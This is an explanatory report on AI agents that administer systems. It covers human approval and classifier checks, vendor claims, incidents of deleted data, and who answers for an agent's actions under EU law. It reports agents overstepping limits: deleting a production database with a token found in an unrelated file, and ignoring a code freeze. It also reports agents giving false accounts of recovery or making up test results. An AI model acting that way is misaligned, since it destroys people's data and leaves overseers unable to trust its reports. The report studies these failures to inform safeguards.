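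The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Turan assumed this kind of decline, but some of it may have occurred because the people who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had little reason to protect it.

A second check adds little if the reviewer isn't paying attention. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. If they had reviewed everything the classifier allowed and behaved the same way, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

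Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Anyone who follows this advice will be using manual approval where serious harm is possible.

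The advice may still be right, because the paid testers' 13.6 per cent is weak evidence about an administrator working on her own company's database who knows what she could lose. Anthropic hasn't measured reviewers like her, and it says that auto mode does not replace careful human review in such cases.

Some heavy users of auto mode also restrict its use. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, have rules that forbid recursive deletion outright. At Garner Health, the platform engineering manager doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. These restrictions are notable because Anthropic chose all three customers for a promotional article.

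### Operations agents in production

The largest published claims about operations agents come from Microsoft, whose figures for Azure SRE Agent are hard to reconcile. *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* (vyomnagrani, 2025), a Microsoft blog post from November 2025, put the total saving at over 20,000 engineering hours. In March 2026, Microsoft claimed over 20,000 hours every month. In April, it claimed more than 50,000 hours over nine months, an average of about 5,600 a month. All three could be true if the savings rose steeply just before March, or if the posts counted different things.

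The terms for what the agent did with incidents vary too. In March it was said to have "mitigated" more than 35,000 incidents, and in April to have autonomously "handled" the same number. In August, Microsoft (2026) reported that the agent had "processed" 1.5 million incidents, which it can do by only reading the alerts.

Microsoft suggests running its Azure agent in Autonomous mode for repeatable tasks such as restarting unhealthy services, adding capacity, rolling back failed deployments and correcting settings that have drifted from a known state. An administrator can reverse most of these actions. In October 2025, Microsoft said that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. Its current documentation lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans, so the agent needs approval by default in fewer cases than it did about a year ago.

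None of these posts gives the share of proposals that engineers accept, and a demonstration from February 2026 suggests why that number would be hard to interpret. A web application had lost contact with its database because somebody had disabled the database's public access. The agent restored public access and added a firewall rule, and Microsoft described the human contribution as "just approval clicks". This was the right repair in the demonstration, but on a real system a security team might have disabled that access deliberately. The health check would pass in both cases, and a log would record the click as an accepted proposal.

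*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends logging acceptance, modification, rejection, override and emergency bypass separately. Such logs would at least distinguish an engineer who approved a restart as proposed from one who first changed which server to restart. Microsoft announced at its Ignite conference in 2026 that the agent would have its own identity in the company's account system. Zheng and colleagues had to infer who acted. A separate identity would remove that need, which would help investigators assign responsibility as well as do research.

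Published results are much more modest than the sellers' claims. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) classifies 22 operations systems built on language models by what researchers had tested them doing. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within tight restrictions. The survey left out claims that appeared only in marketing, which probably explains much of the difference from Microsoft's numbers.

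Zhao and colleagues also grade the evidence for each system, from E0 for an untested idea to E4 for a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and adverse effects. Neither of the two systems that could make changes had E4 evidence. A system that people use in production can reach E3, but in their view this establishes only adoption, so 35,000 handled incidents would not show that outcomes improved.

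Few reports mention harm. In one that does, the developers of DualLane, an operations system, reported 7.1 per cent "agent-induced errors" after more than a year, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*. The figure could mean that the agent made an error in 7.1 per cent of its runs, or that it caused 7.1 per cent of all errors. Every production report in that review, including this one, comes from the operator that built the agent, and no outside group has replicated any of them.

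## Reported incidents of deleted data and outages

Companies that run operations agents publish little about the damage those agents do. Most public information comes from customers who lost data and from journalists who reported on their posts. These accounts often include enough detail to work out which check was missing, but they come from people with something at stake, and some of the detail comes from the agent that did the damage.

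### PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a mismatch in login credentials during a routine task. According to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, which quotes a post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

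Cursor is a programming tool, but its agent was acting as an autonomous operator when it chose and made a change to the hosting on its own. It got access through a token, a password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane wrote that he had no idea it could also delete production volumes.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offers tokens limited to one project or one team's workspace, but this token covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

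If the agent's later account is right, it assumed the volume was only for staging and did not check whether production used it too. Railway's API, through which programs send it commands, then deleted the volume immediately, whereas a person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway had built the API for scripts that do what an engineer planned, and the API treated the agent's request like any other with a valid token.

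A written instruction also came close to covering the case. The agent's reply to Crane quotes a rule against destructive commands in Git, the version control program, unless the user explicitly asks for them. Deleting a cloud volume isn't a Git command, so the rule didn't literally apply. An engineer would have understood that the rule's purpose covered far worse actions, but a written limit extends beyond its wording only if the reader makes that inference.

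The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the database and its backups. According to a Readwise copy of Crane's post, Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the database, and the latest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old.

Reports differ on the date of the deletion and on how much PocketOS lost. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives the date as 24 April 2026. A press report in the same database, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), gives "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday, so the 24th is more likely.

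Accounts of the loss differ mostly because they were written at different times. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". Crane had written that, more than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. The 30-hour figure probably comes from that remark, although Crane was giving the time elapsed when he wrote rather than the length of the outage. Days later, Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored the data, "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all of it back.

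Abdelwahab also explains that the API call made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, so for more than a day Crane believed he had lost data that Railway later recovered. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not customers set up their own.

Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, and it now also delays the deletion of backups. It also offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, which Abdelwahab claims makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is overstated, because an agent can use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

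### Replit and SaaStr

In July 2025, the AI agent of the programming platform Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out the agent in what NDTV calls a 12-day experiment. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote and ran the code.

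Lemkin had declared a freeze, which told the agent to change nothing. He repeated this in capital letters, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings. The freeze was only a written instruction, and SaaStr found that nobody could enforce a freeze on Replit at the time. The agent ran destructive commands when its database queries returned no results.

The agent could reach live data because its working environment wasn't separate from that data. SaaStr accepts some of the blame. It had never imagined that the preview and development versions of its application would share a single database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, described the fault as an agent in development deleting production data.

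The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback wouldn't work. He tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data. According to The Stack, Masad said that Replit had backups and could restore a project's entire state with one click.

The two sides hardly disputed the facts. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production databases, improved its rollback, and worked on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Lemkin had written that he would never trust Replit again, but within days he told Fortune the trial had been a good step on a long journey. He also said he should have challenged the agent when it told him the data was gone.

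### More recent cases

Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed a developer's database. The agent had unlimited rights, and backups restored only part of the data. The incident came a year after Replit's repairs and involved a much stronger model and other companies' software. A better model may confuse the two environments less often, but if it has the same rights, a mistake can do just as much damage.

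In September, a developer claimed that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The claim, reported in TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, comes from a Reddit post that its writer has since deleted, so it's hard to verify. If it's true, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, too fast for users to protect their files by watching the agent and interrupting when necessary, as many experienced users do.

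In the October case, the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the edited episodes had disappeared. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and the agent had deleted the season. The sources estimated the loss at several hundred days of work, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

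TV4's explanation changed, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. TV4 first spoke of a technical fault and said it knew nothing about AI. Its programme director then said that this was not a case of an AI agent acting independently, and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI".

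The second statement could fit Aftonbladet's story if an employee had told an agent to delete something and named the wrong folder, but the last statement contradicts it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private. Without those details or a named witness, outsiders can't tell who is right, and the case shouldn't count as an established example of an agent's mistake. Both sides agree that the edit is gone and that the raw footage survived.

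In a smaller but better-documented case from the same autumn, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message that Claude had accidentally deleted his final syllabus and a year of notes, and hadn't restored them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, he recovered the files through Dropbox, which stores copies online. Because Claude reported the deletion promptly and accurately, Baude knew at once what to look for.

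Reports of outages without deleted data are harder to find. *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a short item on the Russian news site RIAMO, mentions an internal agent at AWS that disabled part of a production environment and left a service down for about 13 hours. RIAMO took this from another outlet's account of a security company's study. The item doesn't describe the agent's task or permissions, or give Amazon's version of events, so it's impossible to say which check failed.

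### What an agent's explanation is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and published the answer as a written confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had violated every principle it had been given. People naturally give such statements weight because a person who confesses normally remembers the act and was reluctant to admit it.

When someone asks an agent why it did something, the harness sends the model the conversation so far, including the commands and their output, followed by the question. The model then generates a reply that fits that text. It may have some limited access to its earlier processing, but nothing in an apology shows that the model used it. A different model given the same conversation could write an equally remorseful account of a deletion it did not carry out.

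An agent's account of its own behaviour also depends on what it is asked. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's agent, when asked to score its behaviour, gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. It also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The agent had nothing to measure with, so the score is not a measurement. The word "panicked" may come from training data, which includes plenty of writing by people who ran the wrong command.

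In *Bad Vibes*, Alvim (2026) argues that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking across a keyboard can. He is right that an agent can't confess, but the comparison is too strong. Unlike a beetle's keystrokes, a model's reply draws on a record of the session and can be correct, as it was with Baude's agent. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* more usefully says that readers should treat details from the chatbot with caution.

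An agent's account of an incident calls for more caution when it gives reasons than when it describes actions. Crane's agent wrote that it hadn't checked whether other environments used the volume, which anyone with its command log can confirm by looking for such a check. It also wrote that it had acted on a guess, but a command log can't confirm why an agent acted. An investigator can use the first statement to find evidence and should leave the second out of the findings.

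An agent's statements about recovery are the most dangerous to believe because they affect what people do next. SaaStr says the false claim about rollback nearly prevented it from recovering its data. After an incident, an administrator should therefore cut off the agent's access, save the harness's log and contact the provider before asking the agent anything. Access should be cut off because the agent may still be working. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. He offers no figures, and Baude's agent did stop and ask, but a larger collection of reports gives his view some support.

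### The 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues based the design of their YoloFS file system on 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from issues filed on GitHub, and the rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the United States' public database of software vulnerabilities (11). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

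The researchers then sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits with a demonstrated attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define a set of labels. An AI agent applied the labels to all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work and refined the definitions. The same team wrote the definitions and judged whether the labels fitted, so the classification of borderline cases depends on its judgement.

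Across the 207 incidents and exploits, overwriting files was the most common kind of misuse, at 44 per cent, followed by deletion at 39 per cent and leaked secrets at 17 per cent. In 42 per cent of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. One agent corrupted a settings file while installing a tool and then deleted the file, along with the access tokens in it.

In 68 per cent of the reports, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21 per cent, it recognised the harm and apologised. In the other 11 per cent, it gave a false account, such as made-up test results or recovery steps. Zhong and colleagues call this lying, but a report can show only that a statement was false, not that the agent meant to deceive. The harm was noticed immediately by 83 per cent of users, while others found out later or never.

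The damage was permanent in 40 per cent of the reports, with total data loss in 23 per cent and partial loss in 17 per cent. Users recovered easily in 31 per cent and with considerable effort in 29 per cent. Zhong and colleagues excluded unknown values from each calculation, so the percentages don't all refer to the same set of reports. People may also be more likely to post about a loss they can't repair.

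For causes, they went back to all 290 reports. A report can count towards several causes:

| What contributed | Reports |
|---|---|
| Protective measures in the harness failed | 147 |
| The model took a wrong action | 130 |
| The harness's access policy was too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| The user had let actions run without approval | 80 |
| The model didn't follow the user's instructions | 56 |
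| The approval request didn't show what the action would do | 31 |
| The model followed an attacker's hidden instructions | 21 |

The wrong actions included pursuing a different goal from the user's, such as deleting files the agent was supposed to archive. In 50 reports, the agent understood the task but did more than the user asked. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. In 27 reports, the agent used a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because "~" is also the command line's abbreviation for that folder.

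The failures to follow instructions in these 56 reports had two main causes, and some reports involved both. In 38, the agent ignored an instruction it still had. In 28, the harness had removed the instruction when it shortened a long conversation. A better model should ignore fewer instructions, but it still could not follow those the harness had removed.

A policy that is too strict can also lead to harm, because users switch it off. One Cursor user disabled the protection against deletions so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. Allowing deletions only in one folder and only for that task would have been safer.

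These incidents involved coding agents, mostly on people's own computers. A server agent with root access would work across the whole machine rather than in one project folder, and other people would depend on any files it damaged.

### Which check would have stopped each case

It is possible to name a check that would probably have prevented most of the individual cases, and another that saved the data or could have saved it:

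| Case | Would probably have prevented it | Saved the data, or could have |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token that worked only for web domains | Recovery by Railway |
| SaaStr | Separate databases for development and production | Replit's rollback |
| Claude Opus 5 | An account with no rights to delete production data | A complete, recent backup |
| *The Challenge* | Unclear, because the cause is disputed | A backup that someone had tested |
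| Baude's notes | Access to a copy of the old notes and nothing else | Dropbox |

The checks in the middle column are all enforced limits, and most are ordinary applications of least privilege. If the agent at PocketOS had had a narrower token, Railway would have rejected its request even if the agent still treated the volume as part of staging.

A self-check would also have worked at PocketOS. Looking up which environments used the volume would have taken seconds. But an agent confident it has the right volume has no reason to look, so the harness would have to require the check before any deletion.

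The effect of requiring human approval would have varied more between incidents. At PocketOS, the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a programmer who saw it next to the agent's summary, "delete the staging volume", might well have approved it. At SaaStr, Lemkin had already said no eleven times and would presumably have refused again, although a rule that blocked all changes would have made it unnecessary to ask him. Baude would surely have refused as well, since deleting a syllabus has nothing to do with page numbers, but the request would have had to wait until he returned from lunch.

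The security company Cyera is more optimistic about approval in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the study behind RIAMO's item. RIAMO reports that Cyera examined 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. Of these, 344 concerned companies and 137 involved actual damage, 65 of them through deleted data. In nearly all cases, the agent had access to a command line or a code repository and didn't ask for confirmation of dangerous commands. Cyera estimates that requiring a human to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344.

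This assumes that a person asked to confirm the action would have refused, which Anthropic's paid testers rarely did. People in a real company might do much better, particularly if they were asked only about irreversible actions, but the lack of a confirmation step doesn't prove that having one would have worked. Cyera also sells software for controlling agents, so it has an interest in concluding that companies need more control.

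Sergei Zhitinsky, founder of the company Git in Sky, suggested a stricter division of work to RIAMO's readers. The agent would collect data and prepare a plan, a person would approve it, and a separate program would carry it out, so the agent would never have permission to delete anything. This would have stopped the agent at PocketOS only if nobody had left a powerful token where the agent could find it.

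The checks in the right-hand column may be more worthwhile, because they don't depend on anyone predicting the mistake. Abdelwahab's advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". PocketOS, SaaStr and Baude all recovered because the agent hadn't destroyed every copy of their data. Crane and Lemkin didn't know they had a surviving copy, which is a good reason to practise restoring a backup before anyone needs it. A drill would also reveal that a backup system has stopped working before an agent or a tired editor deletes the files.

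All of this relies on hindsight. It's easy to name a quick check that would have caught a known failure, but the reports don't include the repairs that the same check would have delayed. An organisation would need to count both the failures caught and the repairs delayed to apply the formula for when a check is worthwhile. Delayed deletion is still a good safeguard, because it rarely holds anyone up unless they need to free space immediately.

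### Why the reports can't give a rate

Calculating the rate of harmful actions requires the number of those actions and the total number of actions of the same kind. Harvard's logs contain agents' commands but don't show which ones did harm. Public reports describe harmful actions but don't give the total. Nobody can calculate a rate by combining the two sources, because they cover different agents doing different work.

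Nobody knows what share of incidents becomes public either. Suppose, for illustration, that the 158 confirmed incidents in Zhong and colleagues' collection came from a million users. The collection would then be consistent with about one user in 6,300 having had an incident, if every incident became public, or about one in six, if only one incident in a thousand did.

Many cases probably go unreported. A company that loses customers' data has little to gain from announcing it, and TV4's story might never have become known outside Mastiff if the season hadn't had a premiere date. Sutter writes in *Poll* that he regularly hears from people at different companies about agents that deleted production data, caused outages or acted after being told not to. These accounts are informal, but few are likely to have reached a public database.

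Dramatic cases are reported many times. One deletion at PocketOS led to a viral post, news articles around the world, several database entries and a blog post by Railway, so counting articles would overstate the number of deletions. Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates, but even their count could rise from year to year just because more people use agents.

Claude Code appears in 97 of the 290 reports and GitHub's Copilot in 28. This could mean that Claude Code is more dangerous, that more people let it run commands, or that its users file more public complaints. Without the number of sessions for each product, it's impossible to tell from the reports which of these explains the difference.

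The 80 reports in which users had let actions run without approval, 28 per cent of the total, are just as hard to interpret. According to Anthropic, about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. If the same held for the other products, sessions without checks would be only slightly more common among the reports than among sessions in general, so the 28 per cent would be little evidence that skipping approval is dangerous. But the comparison is too rough to show that skipping approval is safe, since the two figures cover different products and periods, and many reports omit the user's settings.

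The reports also don't show how often human administrators cause similar incidents. Administrators deleted production databases long before AI agents existed, and a few have published accounts of doing so. To find out whether agents do it more often, researchers would need to compare people and agents with similar permissions and tasks.

Hosting companies are in the best position to measure how often agents delete data by mistake. Railway now holds every deletion made through its API for 48 hours, during which the customer can cancel it. If Railway could tell which requests came from agents, it could publish the share of all agent deletions that customers cancelled, next to the share for people using the dashboard. The figure would be imperfect, because some customers would notice a mistake too late and others would cancel for unrelated reasons, but it would include mistakes that nobody posted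 about.

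## Who answers for what an agent does

An employer can't discipline an AI agent or recover costs from it, so people and companies have to answer for what it does, and usually more than one of them could be held responsible. After the deletion at PocketOS, for example, PocketOS could point to its hosting company's practice of deleting data instantly, and the hosting company could point to the excessive permissions on PocketOS's token.

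Suppose an accounting firm keeps its files on a server rented from a cloud provider. It has bought an administration agent from a vendor, and the agent runs on another company's model. One night the disk fills up, and the agent deletes a folder called `old_clients`. In the spring the firm discovers that the law still required it to keep those records and that some former clients need them.

### Four separate questions

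Asking who is responsible for the loss combines at least four questions:

- Who caused it? The agent issued the command, but somebody gave it the right to delete files, and somebody may have approved the deletion.
- Who had a duty to prevent it? This covers only those who could have stopped the deletion and should have done so.
- Who must explain it? The vendor may hold the only complete log of the session, even if it did nothing wrong.
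- Who pays? The firm's insurer may pay for the loss although it had no part in causing it.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives an example in which four parties can each blame the others for an agent's mistake. A user who lives outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made the model more reliable, and the company that built the agent could have required approval for purchases. The user could have kept control of the money, and the airline could have insisted that a human confirm the booking.

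Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it. They propose agreeing on baseline practices for developers, deployers and users, and then asking who failed to follow them. If the agreed practice was to test backups every quarter and the accounting firm never did, it would bear much of the responsibility. They make no firm recommendation on how to divide responsibility, and OpenAI, as a model developer, has an interest in the answer.

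### From assistant to autonomous operator

What each party contributed depends on whether a person decided on the deletion:

| | If the agent was an assistant | If it was an autonomous operator |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Judged the proposal and started the deletion | Made no decision that night, but may have chosen the mode earlier |
| Employer | Trained her, set her workload and chose the product | Also accepted that nobody would check first |
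| Agent vendor | Designed the request she saw | Chose the default mode and supplied any automated check |
| Model developer | Trained the model that proposed the deletion | Trained the model that decided on it |
| Infrastructure provider | Determined whether the firm could undo the deletion | The same, but with fewer safeguards before it |

With an assistant, the administrator's approval is one cause of the loss, because the deletion would not have happened without it. Whether she failed in her duty depends on what she saw. If the request named the folder and she knew that the firm had to keep client records, she should have refused. If the request was to "remove temporary files", she agreed to something different from what the agent did, and the vendor bears more responsibility. She can explain her approval, but not why the agent made the request.

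The administrator's expertise matters too. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital might bear more responsibility than a consumer who uses a similar app at home. In the consumer's case, more responsibility might fall on the app's developer. An experienced administrator is closer to the doctor, but in a small firm without IT staff, the person approving the agent's actions might be a receptionist, who is closer to the consumer.

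When an agent works autonomously, people make the important decisions before it acts, when they grant its rights and turn on autonomous mode. Sometimes nobody at the firm chooses the mode. Azure SRE Agent's response plans default to Autonomous, so a customer who leaves that setting alone is relying on Microsoft's choice. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier supplied by Anthropic replaces the human approver. A vendor that replaces the human check with its own has a weaker case for blaming the human, though it can still cite any warnings it gave about production systems.

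Of the parties involved, the model developer knows the least about the firm's folders. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, observe that a developer can't foresee every risk of connecting its model to particular tools in a particular environment. But if the same model makes the same mistake for thousands of customers, the developer is in the best position to correct it. Anthropic makes both Claude and Claude Code, so it can't pass that responsibility to a separate vendor.

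The employer's position changes least. Most legal systems make employers liable to outsiders for mistakes staff make in the course of their work, so the former clients would normally claim against the firm even if the administrator had been careless. If no employee made a decision that night, the clients could still argue that the firm set up the agent carelessly. Either way, the firm would then have to try to recover the money from the vendor or the cloud provider.

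### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if she had little control over what happened. Elish compares the operator, who protects the technology from blame, to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank that operators used to estimate it stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

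The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and control passed to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which was the wrong response to a stall. When the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the warning started again. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but hadn't yet replaced those on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots.

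Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes in both cases, and that automation has made flying much safer. She objects that the blame didn't reflect how many other people had shaped the outcome. Certification contributes to this because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can count as having malfunctioned.

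An approval button can have the same effect. The vendor can say that its product asked before deleting the folder, and the employer can say that its administrator agreed. Both would be true even if she had seen 200 requests that day and this one didn't show what was in the folder. The results from Anthropic's paid testers give a company that relies on approvals reason to know that a click doesn't prove anyone checked.

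Elish's example of accidents that produced no crumple zone is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display indicated that it hadn't delivered the dose, so technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. An administrator who approves an agent's request is more exposed to blame than those technicians were, because she has a warning, however poor, and can refuse. An administrator who was asleep while an agent worked autonomously should be less exposed, unless the log lists its actions under her name.

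The obvious reply to Elish is that the firm chose to let an agent delete client records. Whoever grants access creates the risk and can reduce it, so they should answer for it. Under this rule, as under Vermont's policy of holding users responsible, people know in advance who will answer for the agent's actions, and they have a reason to grant less access.

This is a good rule for the firm but can be unfair to the administrator. A partner may have ordered everyone to use the agent, and her predecessor may have given it full rights. The administrator would then answer for access she did not grant and had no authority to remove. The reply is strongest when the person who granted the access also runs the agent, as the founder of a small company might. He is a poor example of a crumple zone, but he too needs accurate information about what the access allows.

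A fairer rule would hold the administrator responsible for an approval to the extent that she had the relevant facts, enough time and the authority to refuse. The employer and the vendor control most of those conditions, so they should be held responsible when any are missing. Elish discusses how the American public and press assign blame, and she does not address legal liability.

### Duties under the AI Act

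The European Union's AI Act assigns duties based on a company's role. In the example, the vendor is the provider of an AI system, the firm is its deployer, and the model's developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk.

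Few administration agents are likely to qualify as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III lists AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud computing and data centres. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property, such as a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. It excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. An agent that controls a data centre's fire protection could therefore be high-risk, while one that frees up disk space for an accounting firm almost certainly isn't, at least on that ground.

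An administration agent can more easily fall by accident under another entry in Annex III, which covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If the firm starts asking its agent which employees visit job websites, the agent may become high-risk without any change to its software.

For a high-risk system, the Act's main duties of oversight and record-keeping are:

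- The system must automatically record events (Article 12).
- The provider must design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much (Article 14).
- The deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26).
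- The deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months (also Article 26).

Under these rules, a firm couldn't meet its duty by having an untrained employee approve the agent's actions. But Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's approach to oversight suits systems designed to work largely without people. Article 14 requires someone who can intervene, and firms often use an autonomous operator so that nobody has to be there at night.

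These duties don't apply yet. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the European Parliament and the Council adopted a law in June 2026 that delays the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify, because the same command-line agent can tidy a laptop or run a power company's servers. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including the instructions and the contract. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the other materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A vendor that advertised its agent for hospitals' safety systems therefore couldn't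 avoid the high-risk classification by excluding that use in the small print.

A vendor that consistently excludes high-risk use can shift a heavy burden to the customer. Under Article 25, a customer who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider. The original provider must normally supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that it owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. The customer would then have a provider's duties without the information needed to fulfil them. That could be reasonable if the customer ignored a plain warning, but it also gives vendors a reason to exclude every difficult use.

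The developer of the underlying model has extra duties if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. This means a risk that can spread widely and significantly affect, for example, public health, safety or the EU market, so the loss of one firm's folder is far below the threshold.

The Act also has no scheme for compensating people who suffer harm, such as the firm's former clients, although regulators can fine companies that break its rules. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

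### Personal data under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies whether or not an agent is high-risk. It divides responsibility between controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, who process it on a controller's behalf. The accounting firm is the controller of its clients' records. The cloud provider is a processor, and so is the agent vendor if it handles those records for the firm. The agent itself can't be a controller or a processor, and the administrator normally acts as part of the firm.

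The deletion is itself a personal data breach. Article 4 defines such a breach to include a breach of security that leads to the accidental destruction or loss of personal data, so theft is not required. Under Article 33, the firm must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. A processor that discovers the breach must tell the firm without undue delay.

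Those deadlines depend on somebody noticing the harm, and agents often don't report the harm they do. The accounting firm learned of its loss in the spring, months after an accurate log would have revealed it. Article 32 also requires security measures appropriate to the risk, such as the ability to restore access to personal data promptly after an incident. A firm with no working backup would find it hard to argue that the agent was the only problem.

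Article 28 requires a contract under which the processor handles personal data only on the controller's documented instructions. If the vendor brings in the model developer to process the data, the vendor remains liable to the firm for the developer's failures. A processor that uses the data for purposes it chooses itself, such as training its own products, becomes a controller for that use.

Article 82 of the GDPR comes closest to settling who pays. People harmed by unlawful processing can claim compensation from any controller involved in it. They can claim from a processor only if it broke a duty the GDPR places on processors or went outside the controller's lawful instructions. If several companies are responsible for the same damage, the person harmed can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then recover the others' shares. A company avoids liability if it proves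 it was "not in any way responsible".

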